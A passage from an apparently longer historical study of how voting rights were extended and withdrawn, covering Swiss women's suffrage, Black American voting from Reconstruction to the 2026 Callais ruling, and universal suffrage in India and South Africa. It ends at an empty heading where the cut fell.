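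Elsewhere, elected politicians could usually pass the reform themselves. In Switzerland, male voters had to agree to it, as Swissinfo, the public broadcaster's international service, points out. A change to the federal constitution needed a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the self-governing states that make up the country. Each canton also decided who could vote in its own elections. According to Studer (2003), in *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*, it took close to a hundred votes at the various levels of government before women could vote everywhere in the country. Existing voters must still agree to any proposal to let resident foreigners vote.

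Swiss women had been pointing out the inconsistency since the start. In 1849 the new federal government punished the leaders of the defeated Catholic cantons with a special tax and the loss of political rights. Some women who had to pay the tax asked how anyone could take away "political rights they have never abused, because they don't have any." In 1886 Emilie Kempin-Spyri, the country's first woman lawyer, asked the courts to rule that the word "Swiss" in the constitution's promise of equality included women. The judges refused, calling this reading "as novel as it is bold", according to Horizons' *Democratic participation doesn't always promote equality* (2026).

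The leaders of a general strike in November 1918 listed women's suffrage second among their nine demands. The strike collapsed within three days. Other European governments had offered women the vote to calm unrest, but the Swiss government did not. The strike damaged the cause, because opponents could now associate women's votes with Bolshevism. In 1919 parliament asked the government to examine women's suffrage. The government did not report until 1951, when it concluded that the time had not yet come.

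In 1929 Swiss suffragists collected about 250,000 signatures, 80,000 of them from men. Studer notes that the men's signatures alone were enough to force a national referendum, but the petitioners did not ask for one. She suspects they doubted they could win, because many of the signatures came from the left and from temperance groups, and local votes had gone badly. Even in the city of Basel, where the left was strong, only 29.2% of men voted for women's suffrage in 1927, and 37.1% in 1946.

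The example of other countries sometimes worked against women's suffrage in Switzerland. Many Swiss regarded their country as the oldest and fullest democracy in Europe, with little to learn from others. In 1930 a government minister, Häberlin, said that Switzerland should accept the risk of not being modern rather than copy other nations. During the cold war, opponents could point out that every communist country let women vote. Which countries have adopted a reform can matter as much as how many, though diffusion theories mostly treat each new adoption as a reason for others to follow.

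### From one-third to two-thirds

In 1957 the Swiss government proposed making civil defence duty compulsory for women as well as men. Women's organisations objected that women should not be given new duties without new rights, and women in the mountain village of Unterbäch defied the authorities by voting in the referendum. The proposal failed, partly for other reasons, but by then the government had put forward a constitutional amendment on women's suffrage, which went to a vote on 1 February 1959.

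| | 1959 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes, whole country | 33.1% | 65.7% |
| Yes votes, Geneva | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Yes votes, Appenzell Innerrhoden | 4.9% | 28.9% |
| Cantons in favour | Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud | All except Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden, Glarus, St. Gallen, Thurgau and the two Appenzells |

Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud, all French-speaking, soon gave women the vote in cantonal elections, which let the rest of the country see what happened when Swiss women voted. Basel followed in 1966.

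The next push came in the late 1960s, when the Swiss government proposed to join the European Convention on Human Rights with reservations, one of them to cover the exclusion of women from voting. The older suffrage societies saw this as a plan to make the exclusion respectable. On 1 March 1969 several thousand people marched on Bern in protest. The main suffrage association refused to take part, and the young radicals of the new women's liberation movement dropped out because the organisers had chosen a day when parliament was not sitting.

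The upper house then abandoned the plan to ratify the convention. By December the government had drafted a new suffrage amendment, and both houses passed it unanimously in 1970. The government had taken 32 years to answer the request of 1919, but this time it acted within ten months. The pressure came more from embarrassment than from law. Swissinfo's *How the global battle for female suffrage influenced Switzerland* describes the country's international reputation as close to collapse. Studer makes a similar point, and adds that the Swiss discovered they were not even eligible to sign. That may be too strong, since the government had planned to sign with reservations, and the convention mentions elections only in a separate protocol, not in its main text.

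Embarrassment explains why ministers acted in 1969, but it is a less convincing reason for some 620,000 men to vote yes in private. A new generation of voters could not have produced the result alone either. Men who reached voting age between the two referendums made up perhaps a quarter of the electorate in 1971. If all of them had voted yes, and every man who died in the meantime had been an opponent, the yes vote would have risen only from 33% to about 58%. The rest of the gain must have come from men who changed their minds and from opponents who stayed at home. Turnout did fall, from about 67% to 58%, but the fall would have had to be very heavily concentrated among opponents to produce the gain by itself.

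*How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement* (2017) compares Catholic and Protestant municipalities in Swiss votes between 1919 and 1984. Support for women's suffrage grew more in Catholic places after the Second Vatican Council of 1962 to 1965, at which the Catholic Church revised much of its teaching about the modern world. Comparing changes in support instead of levels rules out two other explanations: lasting differences between Catholic and Protestant places, and changes that happened everywhere, such as the arrival of the Pill. It does not rule out changes that may have reached Catholic villages later than Protestant towns, such as television or commuting. Still, this is one of the better cases for persuasion in the history of the franchise, because the Council did not alter what Catholic men stood to lose by sharing the vote.

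Politicians' arguments had changed too. In the 1970 debates, almost every speaker promised that women would stay feminine after they gained the vote, and many cited Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud as proof. Studer doubts that all of them believed it, but thinks the rhetoric disarmed the opposition.

### Did direct democracy cause the delay?

Most scholars of the Swiss case blame the delay on the referendum, which left the decision to male voters. Liechtenstein, the only European country with a male electorate that took longer to give women the national vote, also put the question to its men, who rejected it in 1971 and 1973 and narrowly approved it in 1984. American suffragists also lost most of their state referendums.

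Koukal and Eichenberger (2017), in *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy*, use referendums in which Swiss men voted on women's suffrage to compare how support changed in places with stronger and weaker local direct democracy. Their results are consistent with two opposite effects. Men who are used to deciding things together are more willing to include women. But where citizens decide more themselves, each vote carries more influence, so men lose more by sharing it. In a village where 200 men vote directly on the school, the roads and the tax rate, admitting 200 women halves each man's influence over all three. A man who only elects a member of parliament every four years has much less influence to lose. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances of the vote.

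Politicians were also partly to blame for the delay. The historian Yvonne Voegeli found that before the Second World War only eight proposals for women's suffrage reached the voters of a canton or municipality, while twelve failed earlier, in governments and parliaments. The referendum may have contributed to those earlier failures too, because politicians who expect voters to reject a proposal have little reason to put it to a vote.

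Parliament approved the amendment that voters rejected in 1959. If it had been able to decide alone, Swiss women might have had the national vote about twelve years earlier, though most of Europe had already had it for more than a decade by then. That estimate of the referendum's effect may be too high, because members who expected the voters to say no could vote yes without risk, as some French deputies probably did when they relied on the Senate to block women's suffrage. Studer traces the delay more deeply to Swiss national identity, which rested on a democracy that seemed to need no improvement, and argues that the referendum allowed this idea to keep prevailing.

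### Appenzell, 1990

The 1971 referendum gave women the vote only in federal elections, but six of the eight cantons that had rejected it gave women the cantonal vote by the end of 1972. Men there had hardly had time to change their opinion of women, but there was little reason to keep women out of cantonal votes once they could vote for the national parliament. By Studer's account, Solothurn and Graubünden completed the change in 1983, leaving only the two halves of Appenzell to do so.

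Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden both decided such questions at an open-air assembly, where citizens voted by raising their hands. Ausserrhoden's assembly admitted women in 1989. In April 1990 the men of Innerrhoden, a canton of fewer than 15,000 people, refused for the third time. They and their neighbours had been voting alongside women in federal elections for 19 years, so it is unlikely that they were still waiting for evidence. By Koukal and Eichenberger's argument, men should lose the most by sharing the vote in an assembly where every raised hand counts. That cannot be the whole reason, though, because Glarus had a similar assembly and admitted women in 1971.

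Theresa Rohner, who lived in the canton, and other women challenged the refusal in the Federal Court. On 27 November 1990, according to the blog post *in switzerland not all women had right* (2013), the court ruled that the federal guarantee of equality between men and women required it to read the cantonal constitution as including women. Kempin-Spyri had lost with a similar argument a century earlier, and the court had rejected versions of it again in the 1920s and in 1957. Werner Kägi, a leading constitutional lawyer, had said in the 1950s that only a popular vote could end the exclusion of women, though he thought it unconstitutional.

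By 1990 the constitution had an explicit article on equal rights for men and women, which Swiss voters, including women, had added in 1981. The court could also rule against Innerrhoden without challenging the country as a whole, because every other canton had already given women the vote. Swissinfo says the canton's women would still have no say there without the judgment, though by then a fourth vote might well have gone in their favour. Women took part in the assembly for the first time in April 1991.

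## Black Americans and the vote, 1870–2026

Black men in the South began voting in 1867, but by about 1905 the Southern states had removed nearly all of them from the rolls. Black Southerners, this time including women, returned to the rolls in large numbers only after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

### Soldiers, seats and the Fifteenth Amendment

When the Civil War began in 1861, Black men could vote only in five New England states and in New York, where they faced a special property test. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the war. In his last public speech, in April 1865, Abraham Lincoln said he would like the vote to go to Black men who were "very intelligent" and to those who had fought. But between 1865 and 1867, white men in Connecticut, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Ohio and Kansas voted down proposals to let Black men vote.

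Republicans in Congress had a reason to support Black suffrage more strongly than their own voters did. Before abolition, only three-fifths of enslaved people had counted toward a state's seats in the House. After it, all of them would count, so the defeated South would return to Congress with more seats than before the war. If only white men voted there, Democrats would fill nearly all of those seats. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, set a penalty of fewer House seats for any state that kept men from voting, but Congress never applied it.

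Southern legislatures passed laws that tied freed people to plantation work, and in 1866 white mobs killed dozens of Black people in Memphis and New Orleans. In March 1867 Congress overrode President Andrew Johnson's veto and put ten Southern states under army rule. This began Radical Reconstruction, in which Congress used federal power to remake Southern government. To regain their seats in Congress, the states had to hold conventions elected by men of all races and write constitutions that let Black men vote. Army registrars enrolled more than 700,000 Black men. In 1868 the Republican Ulysses Grant won the presidency by about 300,000 votes. Perhaps half a million Black men voted, nearly all for him, so he probably lost among white voters.

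The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in February 1870, forbade any state to deny the vote because of race, colour or previous enslavement. The historian William Gillette argued in 1965 that Republicans mainly wanted Black votes in closely divided Northern and border states. LaWanda and John Cox replied that Republicans had lost votes in the North whenever they backed Black suffrage, so principle must have been part of their motive. Ratification by state legislatures also mattered, because most Northern voters who had rejected Black suffrage in referendums never got to vote on the amendment.

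Congress had considered a stronger version of the Fifteenth Amendment that would also have banned tests of property, schooling and birthplace. It chose the narrower version partly because Northern states had such tests and western members did not want Chinese voters. Massachusetts and Connecticut required voters to be able to read, and Rhode Island still had its property rule for immigrants. The amendment therefore barred states from denying men the vote because of race but still allowed these other tests.

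### Violence first, then law

On Easter Sunday 1873 a white militia in Colfax, Louisiana, attacked Black men who were holding the courthouse after a disputed election. The militia killed an estimated 60 to 150 of them, many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors convicted three men, but in 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions, partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states and not private people. In 1875 armed Democrats broke up Republican meetings in Mississippi. The governor asked for troops, and the Grant administration answered that the public was tired of "these annual autumnal outbreaks". Republicans got seven votes that year in Yazoo County, which had a large Black majority. In 1877 the new president, Rutherford Hayes, stopped using troops to protect the last Republican governments in the South.

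Many Black men kept voting for another two decades, although Democratic officials often miscounted their ballots. In 1890 the House passed, by six votes, a bill for federal supervision of congressional elections. Senators from silver-mining states, including Republicans, helped Democrats shelve it the following January.

Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890 that became a model for keeping Black citizens from voting. Over the next two decades the rest of the South adopted some mixture of three devices. A poll tax was a flat charge, usually a dollar or two a year, that a voter had to pay months before the election. A literacy test required him to read a passage of the constitution, or in some states to explain it, to the satisfaction of a white registrar who chose the passage. A white primary barred Black voters from the contest in which Democrats picked their candidates, which usually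 decided who held office because Democrats won almost every general election in the South. The Supreme Court accepted Mississippi's rules in 1898 because their text did not mention race.

The change came quickly in Louisiana. In 1896 a joint ticket of Republicans and Populists, a party popular with poor farmers, ran strongly for governor and lost amid fraud. The legislature then made every voter register again. In 1898 a convention required each man to show that he could read and write or owned $300 of property. It exempted from these tests men who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, and their sons and grandsons, if they registered within a few months. That date was two months before Congress forced the state to admit Black voters. The convention's president, Ernest Kruttschnitt, said the delegates would rather have written in "universal white manhood suffrage". They put the constitution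 into force without a popular vote.

| Year | Black men registered in Louisiana | Share of the 1896 number |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 130,334 | 100% |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 4% |
| 1904 | 1,342 | 1% |

Black voters were the majority on the rolls in 26 of Louisiana's parishes (counties) in 1896 and in none by 1900. The 1896 figure overstates how many could vote freely, because Democratic officials in plantation parishes often cast or counted Black men's votes for their own party. White registration also fell sharply, since the poll tax, which took effect after the literacy rule, kept many poor white men off the rolls too.

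The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the laws disfranchising Black Southerners mostly formalized what violence had already achieved. J. Morgan Kousser's *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974) compared turnout before and after the laws and found that the laws themselves caused much of the decline. It also found that Democrats from the plantation counties led the effort and were glad to remove poor white opponents from the electorate along with Black ones. This is the party-advantage theory in reverse, though Kruttschnitt's phrase also fits Bateman's point that such coalitions redefine "the people".

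### Why the gains of the 1870s did not last

According to Bateman, Richard Valelly calls this the largest exclusion of voters by an otherwise stable democracy in world history. In *The Two Reconstructions* (2004), Valelly attributes it to parties and courts. Republicans had to build a Southern party from almost nothing, among newly freed men with few white allies, and its leaders soon quarrelled. The Supreme Court read the new amendments narrowly just when that party needed protection. After 1896 Republicans could win national elections comfortably in the North and West, so they could govern without the South.

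In the 1960s Black Southerners joined the Democratic Party, which already had an organisation across the South and depended on Black votes in Northern cities. The Supreme Court upheld the 1965 Voting Rights Act in 1966 and widened its reach in 1969.

With only two cases, it is hard to rule out other explanations. For example, the federal government had far more money and staff in 1965 than under Grant, whose army kept only a few thousand soldiers in the South by the mid-1870s. But Valelly's account can be tested. If organisations and courts sustain voting rights, those rights should weaken when the courts change their minds, whatever the public thinks of racial equality.

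### The way to Selma

Black Americans who had served in the Second World War could still be kept from voting. In 1946, a group of armed white men turned away Medgar Evers, an army veteran of the Normandy campaign, when he went to vote in Decatur, Mississippi.

Between the 1910s and 1970 about six million Black people left the South, many of them for cities in Illinois, Ohio, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York, where they could vote. These states had many electoral votes and close contests, and President Harry Truman was advised in a 1947 strategy memorandum that Black voters might decide the outcome in them. In 1948 he ordered an end to segregation in the armed forces, and that November he won Illinois and Ohio by less than one percentage point each.

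Lawyers attacked the Southern rules one at a time. The Supreme Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915 and the white primary in 1944. The share of Black adults registered in the South rose from about 3% in 1940 to 20% in 1952. But states could replace a rule that was struck down with a new one. In 1921, Louisiana replaced its grandfather clause with a test that let registrars refuse anyone who failed to give a "reasonable interpretation" of any constitutional clause. The Court did not strike down that test until March 1965. Federal laws passed in 1957 and 1960 let the Justice Department sue individual counties. After four years of lawsuits in Dallas County, Alabama, 383 of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age were registered.

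The Cold War also made racial discrimination an embarrassment abroad. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the school segregation case, that discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The historian Mary Dudziak has shown how much this worried presidents and diplomats. The embarrassment explains less about Congress, which faced it for nearly twenty years before passing an effective voting law.

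In the spring of 1963 police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them schoolchildren, and newspapers around the world printed the photographs. In June President John F. Kennedy proposed the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act opened restaurants and hotels to Black customers but did little about voter registration.

Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, then joined a local registration drive in Selma, the seat of Dallas County. It chose Selma partly because the sheriff, Jim Clark, was likely to use violence in front of cameras. On 7 March 1965 state troopers and Clark's men attacked about 600 marchers with clubs and tear gas, and national television showed footage of the attack that evening. Eight days later President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a voting law. The Senate voted 70 to 30 to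 end a filibuster by Southern members, and then passed the bill 77 to 19. The House passed its version 333 to 85, and Johnson signed the act on 6 August. He had told his attorney general to start work on a law months before the march, but the march very probably brought the bill forward.

### Conscience and votes

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 with newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, polls and county election results to measure how protest affected white opinion. It found that nonviolent protest moved coverage and public concern towards civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points in counties near nonviolent protests. Violence by protesters moved public concern towards crime and disorder instead.

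Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots after King's murder in April 1968, because fewer people riot in the rain. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. Rain falls on whole regions, which weakens the method because wet and dry counties that month may have differed politically in other ways. The wide range also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The finding on nonviolent protest is the one relevant to the Voting Rights Act.

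The moral appeal seems to have worked partly because it moved votes. The Fifteenth Amendment already banned racial discrimination in voting when the Senate shelved the 1890 elections bill, but it had little effect for another 75 years. By 1965 Northern Black voters could punish a party at the polls, and television had brought the violence into white homes. Democrats also stood to gain in the South, where Johnson had lost five Deep South states in 1964 while literacy tests kept most Black adults there from voting.

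Party advantage does not explain everything either. Most Southern Democrats voted against the Act, and over the following decades the party lost much of its white support in the region. In the Senate, 30 of the 32 Republicans voted for it, and many of them represented states with few Black voters. They were following either their consciences or their white constituents, about three-quarters of whom favoured the bill, according to a national Gallup poll that spring. A white voter in Oregon gave up nothing by agreeing that Black people in Alabama should vote, whereas Swiss men in 1959 were deciding whether to share their own power, as South Africa's white minority would in the 1990s. Moral appeal seems to have worked in 1965 because it reached people who could decide the matter without giving up power themselves.

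### How the Voting Rights Act worked

Earlier laws had required the government to prove discrimination county by county, while registrars invented new obstacles. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 shifted the burden of proof to the places with the worst records, which now had to show that a new voting rule was not discriminatory before enforcing it.

1. A formula picked out the places. It covered any state or county that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted at that election. It did not mention race. It caught Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia, about 40 counties in North Carolina, and a few places elsewhere.
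2. The Act suspended the tests in those places at once, with no need for a lawsuit. Congress later banned them nationwide.
3. The attorney general could send federal examiners to a covered county to draw up lists of qualified voters, whom local officials then had to accept. The first examiners were at work within a week of the signing.
4. Covered places could not change any voting rule until the attorney general or a federal court in Washington agreed that the change would not discriminate, in purpose or effect. This step, called preclearance, stopped states from replacing one device with the next.

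A separate provision of the Voting Rights Act, Section 2, banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide and had no expiry date. The US Commission on Civil Rights published estimates of voter registration for the period before the Act and for 1967.

| State | Black adults registered before | Black adults registered, 1967 | White adults registered before | White adults registered, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
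| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 69.9% | 91.5% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% | 69.2% | 89.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 93.1% |

White registration rose as well. The tests had kept out some poor white people, and white politicians campaigned to enrol more of their own supporters. Even so, the gap between white and Black registration rates in Mississippi roughly halved, from 63 percentage points to 32.

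Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington's *Valuing the Vote* (2014) examines whether the new votes brought public money. It compares Southern counties with large and small Black populations over about twenty years, separately for states that had used literacy tests and for those that had not, such as Texas and Arkansas. In the states that lost their tests, turnout and state government payments grew more in counties with larger Black populations than in similar counties elsewhere in the South. The comparison removes the effect of changes that reached the whole region, such as new federal programmes against poverty. It cannot entirely remove the effect of changes particular to the former test states, and money sent to a county did not always reach its Black residents. Still, this is firmer evidence that votes attract public spending than the growth of British taxes after 1867 is.

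Even after the Act, most states bar at least some people with criminal convictions from voting. Bateman cites estimates that in 2010 these laws kept nearly 8% of Black adults nationwide from voting, and more than 20% in Florida, Kentucky and Virginia.

### Diluted votes and the Supreme Court

Once Black Southerners could register, officials could still limit their influence by drawing districts in which their candidates would lose. Suppose a state has six seats, a third of its voters are Black, and the two races support different candidates. Black voters elect nobody if every district is one-third Black, but they elect two members if two districts have a Black majority. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that voters who complained of such dilution had to prove that officials intended it. Congress responded in 1982 by amending Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover rules that result in unequal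 opportunity, whatever the motive.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Court struck down the coverage formula by five votes to four because the formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Congress had renewed the Act in 2006 without changing the formula, with the Senate voting 98 to 0. Preclearance stayed in the law but now applied almost nowhere. Within hours, Texas said it would enforce a strict voter identification law that a federal court had blocked.

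Researchers disagree about what followed. The political scientists Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found no fall in Black turnout in the formerly covered places in the first elections afterwards. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, found that by 2022 the gap between white and Black turnout had grown almost twice as fast in those places as in similar places elsewhere. Both findings can be right if anger raised turnout at first and the new rules reduced it later.

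In 2021, *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* made it harder to use Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to challenge rules on casting a ballot. The Court upheld two Arizona rules, 6–3, and told judges to weigh the size of the burden on voters, the state's interest in preventing fraud and whether such rules were common in 1982.

On 29 April 2026 the Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*, again by six to three. Louisiana has six House seats, and about a third of its people are Black. After lower courts found that a map with one majority-Black district probably broke Section 2, the legislature drew a second. Other voters sued, saying the new map sorted people by race, which the Constitution allows only for a compelling reason. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, held that Section 2 had not required the second district, so the state had no such reason.

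Alito also changed the test for future cases. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*, a state now violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that it "intentionally drew its districts" to disadvantage minority voters because of their race. Alito argued that this follows from the text and from the limited power that the Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that such a motive is "well-nigh impossible" to prove. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* argues that the majority undid the choice Congress made in 1982. The objection is strong, because Congress wrote the word "results" into the law to avoid a test of intent. The ruling is also hard to get around because the Court stopped hearing complaints about partisan maps in 2019. Since most Black Southerners vote Democratic, a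 legislature can say that it moved them because of their party rather than their race.

Unlike Louisiana's constitution of 1898, *Callais* did not take away anyone's legal right to vote, but it quickly affected representation. Governor Jeff Landry suspended Louisiana's House primaries, due on 16 May, although candidates had already filed. A month after the ruling, the state passed a new map to eliminate a majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). Cleo Fields, who held the seat, did not run again. Cox (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee that May, described states rushing to remove districts that had given Black voters a fair chance for decades.

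Six Southern states redrew their maps, but Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of them in November, according to the law professor Travis Crum (quoted in Schoenherr 2026, *WashU Expert*). Crum credits a "Black backlash" in turnout. The Louisiana contest went to a run-off. In Alabama, the Supreme Court had allowed a map that, in a lower court's view, was shaped by intentional discrimination and gave candidates favored by Black voters no chance in the 2nd District, but Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, won there.

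Wang, in *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally*, reported for NPR that the next House would have 60 Black members, including non-voting ones, down from 63. The largest fall on record is four, after the election of 1876. Retirements and bids for higher office account for some of the loss, and Democrats did well nationally, so a single election cannot separate the effect of Black turnout from that of the national swing. High turnout can overcome a map that disadvantages Black voters, but organisers have to produce it again at every election, while the map stays in place. State legislatures will draw new districts after the 2030 census, without preclearance and under the weaker Section 2.

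## Universal suffrage in one step: India in 1950 and South Africa in 1994

In January 1950 India's new constitution gave the vote to every citizen aged 21 or over, in a country where more than four in five people could not read. In April 1994 South Africa held its first election open to all adults, after white governments had spent much of the century taking the vote away from people who were not white. In 15% of countries nobody had voted before universal suffrage, but India and South Africa each had a small electorate whose representatives had to agree to the change. India's politicians agreed without being forced by an uprising, while South Africa's agreed after years of strikes and revolt.

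### A divided electorate in India

Under a British law of 1919, about seven million Indians could vote for provincial legislatures. The Government of India Act of 1935 raised the number to a little more than 30 million, or about a fifth of adults, according to *Universal adult franchise was the greatest experiment in India's democratic history*, an extract from Ornit Shani's book *How India Became Democratic*. *Enrolling India*, Ganguly's 2018 review of the book, gives 12% of adults, which looks more like the share of the whole population.

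Under the 1935 rules, which filled 51 pages, people qualified to vote by property, tax, schooling or military service. Voters were also divided by community, and Muslims, Sikhs, Europeans and Indian Christians had their own rolls and chose their own members. The British defended this as protection for minorities. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, thought it kept Indians divided.

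Some provincial officials tried to keep the electorate small. *Designing for Democracy*, a chapter of Shani's book, quotes the government of Bihar and Orissa admitting that it had raised the tax threshold for this purpose. Several provinces made women apply to go on the roll, knowing that fewer would register. In the United Provinces, a British committee had expected 1.5 million women voters, but 520,000 enrolled. In the Khasi Hills, where women owned the property, officials proposed that each woman nominate someone else to cast her vote.

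In 1928, a committee of Indian parties had called for adult suffrage. Its chairman was Motilal Nehru, the father of India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. The Nehru Report said that any artificial limit on voting was "an unwarranted restriction on democracy itself". British officials replied that nobody could run an election for 130 million people, and many Indian members of the provincial legislatures agreed.

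### Voters before citizens

A Constituent Assembly began work on India's constitution in December 1946. Provincial legislators, elected under the narrow franchise of 1935, had chosen most of its members. In April 1947 the Assembly accepted adult suffrage. That August the British divided the country into India and Pakistan and left. About a million people died in the violence of partition, and some 18 million left their homes.

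In November 1947 the Assembly's secretariat wrote to the governments of the provinces and the princely states, which Indian rulers had governed under British supervision. It asked how they would list every adult and what problems they expected, not whether adult suffrage was wise. Most replied that they could do it but worried about paper and printing presses. Only Kutch, a princely state in the west, thought its people too backward for adult suffrage in the near future. Travancore, in the far south, had just registered 2.95 million voters by sending officials to every house. The secretariat adopted its method for the whole country.

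Under instructions of 15 March 1948, officials were to visit each house and list all citizens of 21 or over who had lived in the area for at least 180 days in the past year. Everyone would go on one roll, whatever their religion. Few people had birth certificates, so an officer in Assam suggested checking ages by asking whether people remembered events such as the floods of 1927. The Assembly did not debate the preparation of the rolls until January 1949, after much of the early work had been done. The first draft of the rolls was ready just before the constitution came into force. The final electorate was more than 173 million people, about 85% of whom had never voted for a legislature.

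Shani argues that treating universal suffrage as a clerical task helped to establish it, because officials who might have opposed the principle spent their time on house numbers and forms. Ganguly objects that she neglects the decades in which Congress had organised ordinary people and accustomed its leaders to debate and compromise. His criticism helps explain why politicians chose universal suffrage, which they did before the secretariat wrote its first letter. Shani's evidence better explains why the decision survived partition and reached the villages.

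### Whose names went missing

Some women would not give officials their own names for the electoral roll and asked to be listed as the wife, daughter or widow of a man. Colonial officials had allowed this, but the new government of the United Provinces refused because it wanted to treat women as individuals. It told its officers to publicise the rule in the press and by beating drums. By the first election, the entries of about 2.8 million women, out of nearly 80 million, still gave no name. Officials deleted these entries, so the women could not vote.

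Many refugees had crossed the new border after 30 September 1947, too late to meet the 180-day rule, and the draft constitution had not settled who was a citizen. In May 1948 an official in Assam told his staff to make sure that "not a single individual of this class" got onto the roll, according to another extract from Shani's book published on Scroll.in. Refugee groups wrote to the secretariat in protest. In January 1949 the Assembly resolved that people who had fled disturbances could register by declaring that they intended to stay.

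Ganguly reports that the final rolls still left out about 2.5 million people. They included the residents of Jammu and Kashmir (which Pakistan also claimed), some tribal areas in the north-east, and the Andaman and Nicobar Islands. Officials thought the islands' indigenous inhabitants were incapable of voting. But officials in Bombay agreed to enrol up to 100,000 people who had no fixed home.

India is again arguing over who belongs on the electoral roll. Darshana Mitra, a law professor, writes in *The SIR, A Long Road to Exile?* (2026), an opinion article in The India Forum, that a special revision has cut the rolls in twelve states by a net 52 million names since 2025, about a tenth of the electorate there. Such a revision also removes people who have died or moved, so the figure does not measure how many eligible voters were removed. But people can now be required to prove their citizenship.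 In Assam, officials marked about 300,000 people as doubtful voters in 1997, and some were still waiting for a hearing decades later.

### Why India's leaders took the risk

The Assembly adopted the suffrage clause, now *Article 326*, on 16 June 1949 after only one member spoke against it. Members voiced more doubts in other debates, which Bhatia collects in *Precautions in a Democratic Experiment*. Thakurdas Bhargava wanted to exclude illiterate people for ten years, and Hriday Nath Kunzru wanted to delay adult suffrage for fifteen. Prabhu Dayal Himatsinghka said that many of his colleagues disliked adult suffrage "but they dare not say so", because their leaders had demanded it for so long.

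Several members singled out the tribal peoples, or adivasis, as unfit to vote. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, came from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. Yet even he had told a British commission in 1928 that he would deny the vote to the so-called criminal tribes, whom the police watched from birth.

Bhatia describes three explanations for the decision. The first is that nationalists wanted a country of equal citizens in place of the communities that the British had counted and balanced against each other. The second is that Congress expected the new voters to support the party, as Kazi Syed Karimuddin, a Muslim member, complained in the *Constituent Assembly Debates* (1949). The third, from Ingrid Creppell, is that literacy was too rare in India for people to accept it as a mark of fitness to vote. A literacy test would have left so few voters that even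 a member who liked the idea thought it would make democracy meaningless.

Congress easily won the first general election, held between October 1951 and February 1952, taking 364 of 489 seats with about 45% of the vote. But it had also won under the narrow franchise in 1946, so it did not need the new voters to stay in power. Its confidence better explains why its leaders did not fear adult suffrage than why they wanted it.

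Pakistan inherited the same franchise and also had an indirectly elected assembly, but it held no national election by adult suffrage until 1970. Its ruling party, the Muslim League, had weak support in much of the country and lost badly in East Bengal when adults there voted in 1954. So the end of imperial rule did not by itself produce universal suffrage. India had a party that was both confident of winning and publicly committed, and Himatsinghka's remark suggests that the commitment kept members who had lost their enthusiasm from backing out. The threat-of-revolution theory explains little here. Communists were leading an armed peasant revolt in Hyderabad in the late 1940s, but Karimuddin mentioned the danger that the wide franchise might bring communism to power.

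### How South Africa took the vote away

In 1853 the Cape Colony gave the vote to men of any race who passed a property or income test. In 1910 it joined three other colonies, where the vote was limited almost entirely to white men, to form the Union of South Africa. The Union's constitution protected the Cape's Black and Coloured voters ("Coloured" was the local term for people of mixed descent). Parliament could take away their vote because of their race only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together.

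In 1930 Parliament gave the vote to white women only, and the next year it dropped the property and education tests for white men. These laws more than doubled the white electorate in the Cape and so cut the weight of Black and Coloured votes by more than half, without removing anyone from the roll. The prime minister, J. B. M. Hertzog, had refused to support a law that would also enfranchise women who were not white. In 1936 he got his two-thirds majority, by 169 votes to 11, and moved the Cape's Black voters to a separate roll that elected three white members.

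The National Party won the 1948 election with more seats but fewer votes than its opponents, and began to build apartheid, a system of racial separation enforced by law. Coloured voters mostly opposed the party and could decide several Cape seats. In 1951 it tried to remove them from the common roll by an ordinary majority, but the courts struck down the law. In 1955 the government enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled it with supporters, and by 1956 it had the two-thirds majority it needed. Later laws abolished the separate seats, and by 1970 only white people could vote for Parliament.

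In 1983 white voters approved a new constitution by about two to one. It created separate chambers for Coloured and Indian voters, with 85 and 45 members against 178 for whites, and gave nothing to the Black majority. The government hoped to win Coloured and Indian allies, but most of those voters stayed away from the first elections, in August 1984. On 3 September, the day the constitution took effect, revolt broke out in the Black townships south of Johannesburg. Britain's partial reform of 1832 had satisfied the shopkeepers and left the labourers isolated, but South Africa's failed, partly because the white chamber could always outvote the other two.

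### The price of refusing

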